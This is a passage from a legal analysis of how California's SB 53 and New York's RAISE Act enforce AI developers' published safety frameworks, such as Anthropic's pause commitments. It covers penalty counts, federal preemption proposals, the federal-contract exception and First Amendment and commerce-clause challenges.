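| Second release and second false report | $4 million | $10 million | $14 million |

Even the last total is less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue at the July rate. That total is right only if New York's higher maximum applies to every violation after the first, even within one lawsuit. Anthropic would argue that a "subsequent" violation means one that follows a court's finding of an earlier violation. If a court agreed and the Attorney General brought all four violations in one case, New York's maximum for them would be $4 million.

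The number of violations matters more once New York is involved. If both states count *n* violations and impose the maximum for each, the total in millions of dollars is

*n* + 1 + 3(*n* − 1) = 4*n* − 2.

California's penalties alone would exceed a $100 million gain from ignoring a pause condition only after more than 100 violations. The two states' combined penalties would exceed it after 26. If each day of a 77-day breach counted as a violation, the penalties would be $77 million in California and $229 million in New York.

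New York's courts are unlikely to count violations of a framework by the day. Section 1428 sets a penalty of $1,000 "for each day" a developer fails to register, but section 1427, which covers breaking a framework, refers only to a "violation". A judge could fairly conclude that the legislature would have mentioned days in section 1427 too if it had wanted violations counted that way.

A second enforcer may affect a company's decisions more than a second fine. California's Attorney General might be too busy with other cases, or might accept a developer's reading of an unclear clause, but New York's could still act. If each state had a 25 percent chance of discovering and penalizing a breach, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 44 percent chance that at least one would do so (1 − 0.75²). The real figure would be lower, because both states would often depend on the same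 employee or news report to learn of the breach.

On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Later that month, her office was still looking for lawyers to staff the unit, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

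Courts in the two states could also read the same sentence differently. A California judge might decide that "we aim to obtain an outside test" creates no duty, while a New York judge might find that Anthropic must seriously try to get one. Anthropic would then have to rewrite the sentence or follow the stricter reading for any model it used in both states.

Because the two laws have the same amendment rule, Anthropic could end its promise to pause under both laws by editing one web page, though both states' Attorneys General could still seek penalties for earlier breaches.

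The argument that the RSP itself is a binding framework is no stronger in New York. New York's law defines a framework the same way as California's and includes the same finding that voluntary frameworks were already an industry best practice. Anthropic had no FCF when California's legislature adopted that finding, but by the time New York's did, Anthropic had published the FCF and announced that the RSP would remain voluntary. It had also dropped the RSP's broader promise to pause, so New York's law will never apply to that promise.

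### What will be unclear until 2027 or later

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a release in December 2026 that broke the developer's framework would violate SB 53 but not New York's law. A breach that continued into January, such as training without promised security controls, could violate both.

By the end of November, the state had opened its registration portal and DFS had told developers to file internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. That guidance covers when to file, but leaves open whether DIGIT will use its rulemaking power to say what a framework must contain and, if so, whether it will ask about pauses. Hochul has said the state could look into a "kill switch" for AI, according to Spangler, but a general requirement to build one would probably need a new law.

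In the first enforcement cases, courts will have to decide what "in detail" means, when a violation is "subsequent", and whether the Act covers a model in training outside the state. DIGIT's first annual report, which may recommend changes to the Act, is not due until 2028.

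## Could federal law or the Constitution remove the duty?

Congress could end SB 53's duty to follow a framework by passing a law that overrides it, but had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump opposes many state AI laws, but he cannot repeal one by executive order. A developer could also argue that SB 53 violates the Constitution. The developer's best argument is that the state is forcing it to speak, but this argument is much stronger against the duty to publish a framework than against the duty to comply with one.

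### What the president can do alone

Under the Constitution, valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Congress can list the state laws it wants to override. A court can also find preemption if federal rules leave no room for state rules, if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". That clause mostly restates the constitutional rule, under which federal law overrides only the conflicting part of a state law.

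An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can displace a state statute only if Congress has given the president power to do so. Congress has given the executive branch power over exports, so an export control directive could override a conflicting state rule. The federal government issued such a directive on 12 June 2026, blocking non-U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Congress has passed no similar statute about state AI safety laws.

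Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. California could therefore lose some of that money because of SB 53 and still enforce the law.

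The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced that law in May 2026, before any court ruled. In July, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules impliedly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but does not bind the courts. Broadband Breakfast's account of these efforts mentions no lawsuit against SB 53.

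The department has since merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new group also coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on advanced AI, so it could still challenge SB 53. But National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the memorandum creating the group focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters.

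The administration has had more success opposing state bills before they become law. In February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The accord that Trump signed with Anthropic and five other companies on 29 September 2026 does not affect SB 53 either. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary, and a voluntary agreement cannot preempt a statute.

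### What Congress has considered

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on frontier models, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

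The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would keep the duty to follow one's own framework. It would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, the same verbs as in SB 53. It would also make that duty easier to enforce in several respects.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content of a framework | Ten topics, with the details left to the developer | Nine topics, with minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department |
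| Audit of compliance | None | Every year, by an independent third party |
| Maximum penalty for breaking a framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |
| Injunction | None in the Act | Available to the US Attorney General and to state Attorneys General who opt in |
| False statements | Covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them | Covers only knowing falsehoods in a model's transparency report |
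| Order to halt a model | None | Available to the Secretary of Commerce if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |

If a developer trained a model for 77 days in breach of a promise to stop, the maximum federal penalty would be $77 million, and nobody would have to argue about how to count violations. California's Attorney General could also ask for an injunction without relying on the Unfair Competition Law. But like SB 53, the federal bill doesn't require a pause condition and lets a developer change its framework before publishing its reasons.

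The Secretary of Commerce could halt development even if the developer had never promised to pause. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding of imminent risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover versions of the model that the developer had fine-tuned or merged with another model.

### Would the federal bill end California's duty?

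Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. SB 53's duty to publish a framework is clearly a disclosure obligation of this kind. Its duty to comply with the framework does not clearly fall into any of the three categories, because following a safety procedure is different from disclosing it. California could argue that the compliance duty survives and applies to the framework a developer publishes under federal law.

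A developer would argue that Congress did not mean to leave half of SB 53 in force, citing the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. California would reply that a summary cannot extend the text of a statute. California might add that SB 53's obligations are not "new", though this argument is weaker because the clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them.

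If the clause did end the compliance duty, developers might have no such duty for a while, because section 9 has no delayed start date and they would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. Anthropic could also face less risk over its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). SB 53's rule against false statements covers the RSP, but the federal rule would not, because the RSP is not a transparency report.

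The clause would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so California could probably continue its public nuisance and unfair competition case against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes that suit as a response to a company that "misled and endangered the public".

The bill is unlikely to pass in its July form. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the bill and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline with "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. She has not released the full text, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

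Even a federal floor could displace part of SB 53. If courts compared the two laws duty by duty, California's broader rule on false statements should survive. Its compliance duty might not, because it has no audit or daily penalty and so could count as weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues also report that the new version would require disclosures and audits about AI systems that help build new models. Those rules would cover the kind of automated research that Anthropic's promises of delay depend on.

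Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

### When a federal contract requires delivery

SB 53 also does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government entity. Suppose a developer's framework bars it from deploying a model with dangerous cyber capabilities until an outside laboratory has tested the safeguards. The developer has contracted to deliver the model to a federal agency for its staff to use by 1 June, but the laboratory will not finish testing until 20 June.

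To run the promised test before deploying the model, the developer would have to deliver late and break the contract. SB 53 therefore does not apply to the delivery, and California cannot seek a penalty for it, though this result depends heavily on the details.

| Change to the example | Does SB 53 still require the developer to wait? |
|---|---|
| The contract allows late delivery if safety tests are unfinished. | Yes, because the developer can obey both. |
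| The developer also releases the model to the public on 1 June. | Yes, for the public release. The contract requires delivery only to the agency. |
| The agency wants the model mainly in order to evaluate it. | No, because giving a model to a third party for evaluation is not deployment under the Act. |
| The framework also forbids further training, and the developer cannot deliver on time without it. | Probably not. The exception would cover the training as well. |

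The last case could matter most for a pause condition, because the contract would excuse the developer from a pause that also protected the public. After training the model for the agency, the developer could sell it to other customers, as long as it met the framework's conditions for that release.

The Act does not require the contract to predate the framework or the dangerous test result. So a developer that wanted to avoid a pause could sign a contract with a tight deadline after its model crossed the threshold, if an agency agreed. A court might refuse to recognize a conflict that the developer created on purpose, but the exception's wording does not clearly allow this.

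### Does SB 53 burden interstate commerce too much?

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden it. The technology industry often complains of such a burden. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But the estimate covers state AI laws in general and depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast notes, so it is poor evidence of what SB 53 costs.

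The Supreme Court made this objection less likely to succeed in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces. Almost all the pork sold in California came from other states, so the law mainly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state could not regulate farming outside its borders. The court rejected any general rule against state laws that have large effects elsewhere but do not favour local businesses. It also upheld the dismissal of the claim that the law's costs outweighed its benefits, though the justices disagreed about why.

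SB 53 treats developers in California and elsewhere alike. A developer can use one framework in every state and chooses most of its contents, so following it everywhere is a modest burden compared with rebuilding barns.

Unlike California's pork law, which regulated pork sold in the state, SB 53 does not expressly require any connection between a model and California. That difference helps a challenger. Read literally, the Act covers a Texas company that trains a model in Texas and never offers it to Californians. A court could avoid this problem by interpreting the Act not to cover such a company. Anthropic could hardly use this argument, because it is based in San Francisco.

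### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech. A state can usually require a business to disclose facts about its products if the facts are uncontroversial and the requirement isn't too burdensome. If the state compels a company to give opinions on a contested subject, a court may apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail that test.

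*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required social media companies to report to the state Attorney General on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated such posts. California called the requirement a transparency measure, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny because the reports would make companies take positions on controversial political questions. The court concluded that the reporting rules probably violated the First Amendment, and California later agreed not to enforce them.

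A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had blocked a rule that made online businesses assess and report the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content. That rule is closer to SB 53 because it also required companies to give an opinion about the dangers of their own products.

Later rulings on California's AI laws have been mixed. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a law on deceptive AI-generated election content, including its requirement that creators label parody. In a preliminary decision in March 2026, another judge refused xAI's request to suspend a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The first law regulated political speech, while the second requires companies to disclose facts about a product.

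Some of what SB 53 requires developers to disclose is plainly factual, such as a model's release date and supported languages. A framework is mostly factual too, since it describes what the developer does. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because the developer must report its conclusions about whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely that is.

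California would answer that weapons and cyberattacks, unlike hate speech, are product safety issues, and that SB 53 lets a developer report that it thinks the risk is negligible. These are good answers, and the duty to publish a framework would probably survive. But compelled speech is still the strongest constitutional objection, because the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, has twice blocked California reporting rules on this ground. Since the pork case, the commerce objection has had no comparable precedent to support it.

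This objection is much weaker against the duty to comply. Running a test or suspending a training run is conduct, which the state can regulate even when a document describes what the company must do. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had named a source after promising not to. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from damages for breaking the promise, partly because they had chosen the obligation themselves.

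A developer could argue that the newspapers made their promise freely, whereas SB 53 requires it to write a framework. But the Act does not require the framework to contain a pause condition, so a developer that includes one also does so freely. The developer might also argue that releasing a model is speech, so a penalty for releasing one restricts expression. Even if a court agreed, the penalty would depend on whether the developer had skipped a promised safety step, not on any message in the model's output, and courts usually judge such rules less strictly.

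If a court struck down the duty to publish, the duty to comply could remain. Under SB 53, if one provision is invalid, the others stay in force where they can work without it. A developer would still have to write a framework and follow it, and the Attorney General could still seek a penalty for a breach. But he might need a subpoena to find out what the developer had promised, and outsiders would have no published framework to compare with the developer's conduct.
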